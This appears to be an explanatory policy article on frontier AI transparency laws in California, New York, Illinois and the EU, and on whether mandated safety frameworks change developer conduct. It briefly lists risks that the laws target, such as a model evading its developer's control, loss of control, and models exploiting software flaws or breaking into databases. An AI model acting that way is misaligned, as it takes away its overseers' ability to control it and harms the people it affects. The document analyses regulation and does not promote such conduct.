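# Frontier AI transparency laws and the safety frameworks companies publish to comply

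## The laws, whom they cover and how they came about

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its own models, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a system that escapes its operators' control. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written the practice into statutes and an official code, but developers still choose the thresholds, test their own models and report the results. The United States had no comprehensive federal rules as of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, so it matters most there whether pressure to disclose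 leads companies to do real safety work or only to write vague, heavily lawyered documents.

### Voluntary frameworks, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first prominent framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and set security and deployment safeguards for each level. If tests showed that a model had a given dangerous ability, the company had to put the matching safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Nobody outside these companies could enforce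 the frameworks, and each company could rewrite its own at any time.

The practice spread at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that point. These promises went further than the later American statutes, none of which obliges a company to hold a model back. But the pledge had no enforcement mechanism, and several signatories missed the deadline.

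### California: a veto, a report and SB 53

Before California required disclosure, its legislature passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI law. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. It would also have required them to be able to shut models down and to have yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as harmful and that a law covering only the largest and most expensive could give the public a false sense of security.

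Newsom then turned to a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In their final report, in June 2025, they recommended an approach of "trust but verify". They argued that the state should draw on what developers disclose, because developers know the most about their own systems. They also recommended that the state create ways to check the disclosures, including third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

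Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, pending since January. He amended it the month after the report appeared, adding a duty to publish detailed safety protocols, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The successive bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version required independent yearly audits from 2030 and a protocol written "in specific detail". Legislators removed both requirements before the final vote, which weakened the bill's provisions for verification. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate agreed 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

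SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination, privacy breaches or everyday fraud.

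For these risks, the largest developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework (the statutory name for a safety framework) that covers ten listed topics. They must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The legislature presented these requirements as building on existing practice. It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

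### New York and Illinois

New York weakened its bill in the same way, but in less time. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 with a ban on dangerous releases much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with California's, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported, and legislators negotiated to restore some provisions. She signed the original on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that an amendment would follow. The amendment was signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

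The bargaining gave New York several provisions that go beyond California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, copies California's ten topics almost word for word but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator, that can write rules and charge developers for its running costs.

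Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI transparency law in July 2026, when it enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. The act closely follows the other two states' laws but makes one large addition, a yearly independent audit, which California had dropped. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same firm considers the three statutes similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Federal attempts to override such laws had produced no statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends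 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU arrived at safety frameworks through general product regulation. Its 2024 AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to nearly all of these providers and covers technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

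These articles are short, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after it was due. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, acting through its AI Office, could not enforce them or fine providers until 2 August 2026.

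Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. The running list on the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller European firms. Most of these smaller firms probably do not have a model large enough for the safety chapter to apply to them.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In a statement carried by Euronews in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that he said went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which it announced in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. According to TechInformed, xAI accused the rest of the Code of overreach, and no Chinese developer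 was among the signatories. Articles 53 and 55 still apply to Meta, but the AI Office has no agreed standard for judging its safety work.

### Which developers the laws cover

All three state laws use the same thresholds for training compute and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. Smaller ones must still produce a basic transparency report and incident reports, although the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers.

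Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold as the bill he had vetoed for relying on size. The law added a revenue test, which exempts start-ups from the heavier paperwork. New York's rewrite also dropped a clause that would have covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the provider's revenue, though the provider may try to rebut the presumption. Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, gives OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini as examples of models above the threshold.

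It is harder to tell which models pass the American threshold, because developers seldom publish compute figures. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number at only a handful today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had used several times 10^26 operations, but judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 had needed less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A newer, more capable model can therefore be closer to the threshold than an older one, or below it. Since the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model, a company could be a large frontier developer because of one large training run and not have to publish a report for its next release.

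No state has published a list of covered companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely to meet both tests. Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on how much compute they used to train their own models. Crowell & Moring reads the statutes as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever it is based, which would include Chinese companies that meet the same tests. New York should provide a partial list after January 2027, when large frontier developers must file disclosure statements and DFS must publish the names of those that have filed.

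By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Among other factors listed on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, which at present is mostly not possible. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow lets risky models escape.

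| Instrument | Dates | Coverage | Main duties | Reports go to | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 Sept 2025; in force 1 Jan 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; framework only for developers above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; transparency report for each model; report incidents within 15 days | Cal OES | $1 million per violation |
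| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 Dec 2025; rewritten 27 March 2026; in force 1 Jan 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, but incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | DFS | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026; in force 1 Jan 2027; framework and audits from 1 Jan 2028 | Same as California | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly independent audit | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Civil penalty, with a separate cap for repeat violations |
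| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Duties from 2 Aug 2025; enforcement from 2 Aug 2026 | Article 53: general-purpose models; Article 55: systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation and copyright policy; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, security and incident reports | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published 10 July 2025 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Framework, a Model Report for each model, incident reports | AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |

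For the Illinois reporting deadline and recipients the table follows Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### A plan to follow or a result to achieve

A legislature that wants safer models can require a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, or it can specify what the plan must achieve. New York's two texts, written within a year of each other, show how much this choice matters.

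The original act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes similar to those in California's law. A safety protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if the company carried them out, so a document with only weak protections would not have qualified. The rewritten act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and does not specify how far the risk must fall. It also cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation now costs at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later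 one at most $3 million, down from $30 million.

SB 53 works the same way as the rewrite. California's Attorney General can sue a company for omitting a required topic, breaking its own framework or making materially false statements about it, but not for setting its thresholds too high. The legislature acknowledged this gap in a finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but a finding imposes no duty. The law therefore gives developers an incentive to commit to less, because weaker commitments are harder to breach.

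There is still a serious case for plan-based laws. In her memorandum on the original RAISE Act, Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, because there is no agreed method for deciding when the risk from a new model becomes unreasonable. A developer would have learned the standard from a court, possibly after the harm. A legislature that wrote precise thresholds into the statute instead would have to guess, because the science is still changing. Plan-based laws avoid both problems by leaving the judgement to the developer, so their effect depends on how precise the developer chooses to be.

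The EU Code falls between the two kinds of law and prescribes a sequence of steps that no state law contains. A signatory must identify systemic risks, including four named in the Code: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must analyse each risk, compare the result with criteria it set beforehand, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. But the signatory writes the criteria, so it can complete every step properly and still accept a level of risk that an outsider would reject. The AI Office may dispute that judgement, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand further safeguards. Neither Cal OES nor DFS has a comparable power.

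## How publication could change what developers do

Officials in California and New York cannot order a developer to strengthen a weak safety framework, so the two laws can improve safety only indirectly. Customers, employees and investors may put pressure on a company whose framework looks poor, and rivals may copy a good one. Lawmakers may learn enough from the frameworks to write better rules, and a company may discover risks while writing its own. There are decades of evidence on how often disclosure has these effects in pollution, food safety and corporate reporting.

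### Pressure from readers and rivals

Doshi, Dowell and Toffel describe how stakeholders use the information a disclosure law makes public to press a company to change conduct they dislike. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could read both frameworks and prefer the company that better protects its models from theft. An engineer could turn down a job, or a shareholder could ask why the company had dropped a threshold that a competitor kept.

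Greenhouse gas reporting in the United States gives some indication of how strong such pressure can be. A federal programme requires large industrial sites to publish their emissions but not to reduce them. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), which summarises work by Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang, reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 7 per cent at the large power plants covered by the programme. The effect seems to have been larger at plants owned by publicly traded companies. The Niskanen Center's *Public Disclosure Affects Emission Rates at Fossil Fuel Fired Power Plants* reports that emission rates fell by 10 per cent at these plants and by 14 per cent at those owned by companies in the S&P 500 share index. Shareholder pressure is a plausible reason, though the largest listed companies also have more money to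 spend on cleaner plants.

Rivals can learn from disclosures too. Tomar (2022) studied manufacturing sites that had to report their emissions from 2010 and whose emissions had mostly been unknown. He found that emissions fell 7.9 per cent after disclosure and attributed part of this to benchmarking, in which managers compare their site with its peers. An AI developer could similarly adopt a rival's test or threshold. Copying can also spread bad practice, because a company that sees a careful competitor relax its safeguards has less reason to keep its own.

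Emissions rose by at least 25 per cent at some small power plants, which were exempt from reporting, and the Niskanen Center describes companies moving production to sites outside the programme. An AI developer could similarly shift risky work to models below the compute threshold. AI risk is also harder to compare. Anyone can rank power plants by the tonnes of carbon dioxide they emit, but there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, so a customer comparing two frameworks may be unable to tell which company is safer.

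### Evidence for later laws

California's expert group relied on a different argument, which does not depend on customers reacting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an international scientific review had called an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act before they understand a risk may write useless rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The group recommended disclosure and incident reporting, which would produce evidence in the meantime.

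The group drew on the history of tobacco and oil. Companies in both industries studied the harm their products caused and kept much of what they learned from the public, which delayed regulation and left governments dependent on interested parties. The group said AI companies need not share those motives. But it cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers that gave them an average of 47 per cent for transparency about risks and 31 per cent for transparency about their efforts to reduce those risks. With better information, the group argued, a government could see whether it needed stricter rules and could direct its few investigators to the right companies. It called transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" and said it often needs separate verification.

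The Carnegie Endowment returned to this argument in November 2026, more than a year after SB 53 passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, with public bodies checking what companies disclose. It adds that further policy should follow SB 53, and that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become real, such as models that exploit unknown software flaws or break into outside databases. Several contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the law, including Cuéllar at Anthropic and Michael Chen at Cal OES.

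*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group for stricter AI rules, disputes the "verify" half. It points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Without checks, lawmakers would also learn mainly what companies wanted them to know, and a company that expects its disclosures to lead to tougher rules has a reason to disclose less.

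Lawmakers may still learn from published frameworks that don't inform customers. If a legislature asks companies for plans and receives only generalities, it learns that the next law needs to be more specific. This helps only if someone in government reads the frameworks and the legislature acts on the findings, which could take years.

### The work of writing a plan

To write an honest plan, a company must first find out what could go wrong. Scholars call laws that rely on this "management-based regulation." These laws require a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for reducing them and, in some versions, follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts this approach with the two usual ways to regulate, dictating the equipment or methods a firm must use and limiting the harm it may cause.

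Coglianese and Lazer argue that this method suits industries where firms differ or change quickly, so no single technical rule fits them all, and where officials cannot easily measure the harm. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because its science is unsettled and there is no agreed way to measure its risks.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that reviewing every plan in advance becomes too expensive when there are many sites and few officials. Federal safety rules for hazardous chemicals, for example, covered more than 25,000 sites. But this usual reason for not reviewing plans in advance hardly applies to frontier AI, because only a few companies have to publish a framework, and a small state office could read every one closely and send back the weak ones.

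Requiring a firm to plan can change what it does even without a threat behind the requirement. A firm may overlook improvements that would pay for themselves because it expects the search for them to cost more than it would save. Once the law requires the search, the firm may choose to act on what it finds. Massachusetts built its Toxics Use Reduction Act on this idea. Firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must analyse where the chemicals go and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. They do not have to carry out the plan or publish it, but about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

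SB 53 differs from the Massachusetts law on both points because it requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them. Coglianese and Lazer show how a duty to follow the plan can discourage planning. In their model, a firm first decides whether to plan by weighing the cost of planning against the penalty for having no plan and the gain it expects from acting on the results. After planning, it decides whether to carry out the plan by comparing the actual gain or loss from doing so with the penalty for ignoring the plan.

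Suppose planning gives a firm a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the firm will discover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then force it to spend $2 million on this measure. The expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), so the firm would now rather not study its risks.

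A penalty for failing to plan can overcome this reluctance, but the firm still has a reason to write a plan that contains nothing expensive. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may leave out hazards that inspectors would be unlikely to find on their own. Often only the firm's own expertise can reveal these hazards, and that expertise was the reason for asking the firm to plan. Unless the regulator can see the data behind the plan and has the skill to judge whether the plan fits the data, firms will tend to write the plans that cost them least. California's Attorney General can compare a company's conduct with its framework, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to compare the framework with the company's test results.

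A published framework is an unreliable guide to the developer's safety work. One developer may study its models thoroughly but let its lawyers remove the details from its framework, while another may publish a long, confident document that its engineers never read.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that companies would disclose everything even if no law required it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose that four developers would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a safety test that customers trust, and that each can publish its score or stay silent. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 2.5, so the developer with a 4 gains by publishing. Customers then expect an average of 2 from the remaining three, which gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish. The developer with a 2 follows, because customers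 would otherwise assume 1.5. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument also applies to vague statements. In these models, a seller must tell the truth but can be as vague as it likes, and a sceptical buyer assumes the worst that the wording allows. If customers read frameworks this way, a promise of "appropriate" safeguards would earn a company no more trust than a promise of the weakest safeguards that could be called appropriate. Companies with strong safeguards would then describe them precisely.

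Unravelling needs conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. Sellers must be able to prove what they disclose, and Milgrom's later survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), defines its subject as games in which sellers provide verifiable information. AI companies usually cannot prove their safety claims, and outsiders seldom have the access to check them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with training data. A model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, so an outsider with only the model can rarely confirm which data the developer used. A claim that safeguards would stop a skilled attacker is at least as hard to check, especially if the developer keeps the test secret to avoid helping attackers.

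Later theorists showed that full disclosure also breaks down when buyers are unsure whether the seller has the information. If a developer publishes no result for some danger, it may have found a bad result or may never have run the test. Finally, buyers must be able to rank the disclosures, but each company defines its own capability thresholds.

The law now requires large frontier developers to publish something on each of ten topics. It does not give readers a way to check or compare the claims, so readers may treat a careful framework and an empty one alike. If they do, the company that wrote the careful framework has taken on extra obligations and gained nothing from them.

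### A precise pledge against a vague one

Those extra obligations could cost a company money, because SB 53 lets the state fine it for breaking its own framework. A developer might, for example, have to choose between a precise sentence and a vague one. The precise one is: "We will not release a model that passes our weapons test until outside experts have spent four weeks trying to break its safeguards." The vague one is: "Before release we will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

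A pledge binds when it requires something the company would rather not do. Suppose the precise pledge has a 20 per cent chance of binding during the year, and the vague one a 2 per cent chance because the company can call almost any safeguard appropriate. If the company breaks a pledge, the chance that someone detects and proves the breach is 50 per cent for the precise pledge and 10 per cent for the vague one. A proven breach costs the company a $1 million fine and $50 million in lost business and damaged reputation. Keeping either pledge when it binds causes a delay that costs $100 million.

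When a pledge binds, the company takes the cheaper course. It can accept the delay, or it can break the pledge and risk the consequences:

expected cost of a pledge = chance it binds × the smaller of (cost of delay) and (chance of detection × (fine + reputational loss))

Breaking the precise pledge costs 0.5 × $51 million, or $25.5 million. This is much less than the delay would cost, so the company breaks the pledge, which has an expected cost of 0.2 × $25.5 million, or $5.1 million. The vague pledge has an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.1 × $51 million, or about $0.1 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

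| Assumption changed | Precise pledge, if it binds | Expected cost of precise pledge | Expected cost of vague pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Company breaks it | $5.1 million | $0.1 million |
| No fine | Company breaks it | $5.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Fine of $10 million | Company breaks it | $6.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Detection ten times less likely for both pledges | Company breaks it | $0.5 million | $0.01 million |
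| Delay costs $10 million | Company keeps it | $2.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Reputational loss of $300 million | Company keeps it | $20 million | $0.6 million |
| Fine of $500 million | Company keeps it | $20 million | $1.1 million |

The company breaks the vague pledge, on the rare occasions when it binds, in every row.

Abolishing the fine in the first row, or multiplying it by ten, does not change what the company does. The company keeps the precise pledge only when the chance of detection multiplied by the total loss exceeds the cost of delay. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a $1 million fine, the reputational loss would have to exceed $199 million. If ARI is right about how breaches will be discovered in California, 50 per cent is probably too high, and the loss would have to be larger.

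Under the original assumptions, the company would write the precise pledge only if customers, staff and investors valued it at $5 million more than the vague one. That is a small sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so even modest demand for precision could be enough. But if readers cannot tell the two pledges apart, or do not believe either, the company gains nothing from precision and chooses the vague pledge, even if there is no fine.

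The last row shows why heavier fines alone might backfire. A $500 million fine makes the company keep its precise pledge, but that pledge then costs about $19 million more than the vague one, up from $5 million. More companies would then choose the vague pledge, so a legislature that raises the fine also has to require a minimum of precision, as New York tried to do with the words "in detail".

The example leaves out two reasons for a company to keep its promises. Many people at these companies care about safety for its own sake, and some would leave if their employer broke a public promise. A company that published a pledge it never meant to keep could also face a claim that it had made a false statement. However, neither reason would lead a lawyer to write a more exact promise.

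### What mandatory disclosure did elsewhere

The best-known American precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress required manufacturers to tell the public each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law did not require them to release less, but reported releases fell by 46 per cent over eleven years, a figure advocates of disclosure have cited ever since.

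Part of the fall was probably due to how companies reported. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research for the Environmental Protection Agency, Stavins and Miller examined plants in Massachusetts, where a firm must report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. A plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data, although it may still pollute. They estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the state's apparent decline. It could also distort comparisons between plants. When they sorted plants into four groups by reported releases, the ranking could be wrong 45 per cent of the time.

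*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution plans and toxic releases, explains that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. Similarly, a rise in reported AI incidents could mean that more accidents happened or that companies reported them more honestly.

The evidence for mandatory planning is better. In the 1990s, 14 states began to require plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants subject to such laws with plants that were not, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants under a planning mandate cut their total releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The comparison matters because releases were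 falling almost everywhere. Massachusetts credited its law with contributing to an 87 per cent cut in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but Coglianese and Lazer note that other New England states without such laws also did better than the national average.

Bennear's study is the strongest reason to expect some benefit from SB 53, but it covers a different kind of law. In Massachusetts, at least, the plans were confidential and not binding, so a plant could be frank about its problems at little risk. Frontier AI frameworks are public and enforceable, so developers have to consider how a prosecutor or a journalist might use each sentence.

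American food safety rules are closer to SB 53, because they require firms to follow their plans. Since the late 1990s, meat, poultry and seafood processors have had to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them. Forty-two had not fully analysed their hazards, and the rest of a plan depends on that analysis. The department had inspectors at every plant, but most lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself and could check only whether workers followed it. Officials in two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

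Safety nevertheless seems to have improved. *Salmonella* in the department's meat samples fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, and illness from seven major food bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who collected these figures, warn that the data do not control for other causes. Unlike any AI regulator so far, the department was able to test the product itself, so it had a measure of success that did not depend on the firms' paperwork.

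Restaurant hygiene grades are the classic example of successful disclosure. From 1998, Los Angeles County required restaurants to display the letter grade from their official inspection where customers could see it before sitting down. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) later disputed the health result, attributing it to a salmonella outbreak that had raised illness rates in southern California before the grades were introduced. The change in customers' behaviour is easier to accept, because the grade was simple and came from an inspector.

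Britain's modern slavery law shows how little a mandate can do without any of these features. Since 2015, companies with a turnover of at least £36 million have had to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The act suggests topics but does not require them, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The main sanction is a court order, which the government has to seek. An independent review in 2019 estimated that about 40 per cent of the companies covered were not complying at all. SB 53 is stricter because it has compulsory topics and fines, but it also leaves the quality of the answers to the company.

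The closest parallel to the choice between a precise and a vague pledge is how companies report cyber risk to American investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule required listed companies to report a breach within four business days of deciding it was material, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The SEC also pursued companies for misleading statements. In 2024 the technology firm Unisys paid $4 million to settle charges that it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew intruders had already taken data.

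The case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers used to reach its customers, depended on how specific the company's statements were. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the Commission's claims. He considered general assurances in press releases and blog posts too vague to mislead investors, but he let the claims about a security statement on the company's website go ahead because it described particular practices for passwords and access. The Commission dropped the case in November 2025. Lawyers who review safety frameworks could conclude that detailed statements carry more legal risk than vague ones.

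### The general case against disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider consider such disappointments normal. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice, read and understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each step often fails. Many people, for example, accept privacy policies without reading them. Lawmakers keep adding mandates anyway, because these cost the state little and offend few people.

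Their argument is strongest for ordinary consumers who receive too many documents. It applies less to a frontier AI framework, which may have only a few hundred serious readers, most of them journalists, researchers, rivals and officials who can understand it and read it as part of their job. The final step is the weak point, since most of these readers cannot refuse to buy from the developer or order it to change. The Californian working group hoped that they would spot problems early and alert people with more power, but those people would still have to respond.

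Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic. In *Full Disclosure* (2007) they argue that transparency works when people use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice and respond to the reaction. A grade in a restaurant window meets that test. But their study of 18 disclosure policies, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that many were ineffective or counterproductive because the information was poor or companies used loopholes. Shen and colleagues find the same weaknesses in laws on AI training data. The required details often do not serve the law's stated purpose, nobody can readily check them, and publication does not necessarily lead developers to change anything.

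### Conditions to check against frontier AI

The record in other industries suggests that publishing safety frameworks will change what developers do to the extent that the following conditions hold:

1. Readers can rank the documents. Someone who has read two frameworks should be able to say which company would stop or delay a dangerous model sooner.
2. An independent person sees the evidence behind the claims. This could be an official, an auditor or an outside tester, provided that the developer cannot choose what they see.
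3. Someone with power over the company uses the framework. There should be cases of a lost contract, a resignation, a question from investors or an investigation that began with what a framework contained.
4. Breaking a pledge costs more than keeping it. The best sign would be a release that a company delayed because its framework required it and its commercial interests did not.
5. The law penalises vagueness as well as broken promises. An official would have to be able to reject a framework for being too general, and to have done so at least once.
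6. Risky work stays within the reach of the law, and does not move to models below the compute threshold or to uses that companies need not report.
7. Developers can admit problems safely. If they can, published documents should contain findings that embarrass the company, such as failed tests or safeguards that did not work.
8. Legislators learn from the disclosures, so that later amendments respond to what the frameworks and reports contained or left out.

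## What a published framework must contain

Readers can rank two safety frameworks only if both contain something specific to compare. SB 53 lists ten topics but sets no minimum for what a developer must write under any of them. The EU Code requires much more than the state laws, though it lets companies withhold most of what they write from the public.

### Describing an approach

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic. A company can meet this duty by accurately describing almost any practice, including a poor one, whereas a duty to set thresholds would oblige it to have some. For example, a developer that never hires outside testers could probably comply by writing that it relies on its own staff and considers outside help case by case.

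California's Attorney General could argue for a stricter reading. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a protocol is normally a set of steps, so a page of general assurances might not count as a framework. The legislature also found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary and instructed courts to construe the act liberally.

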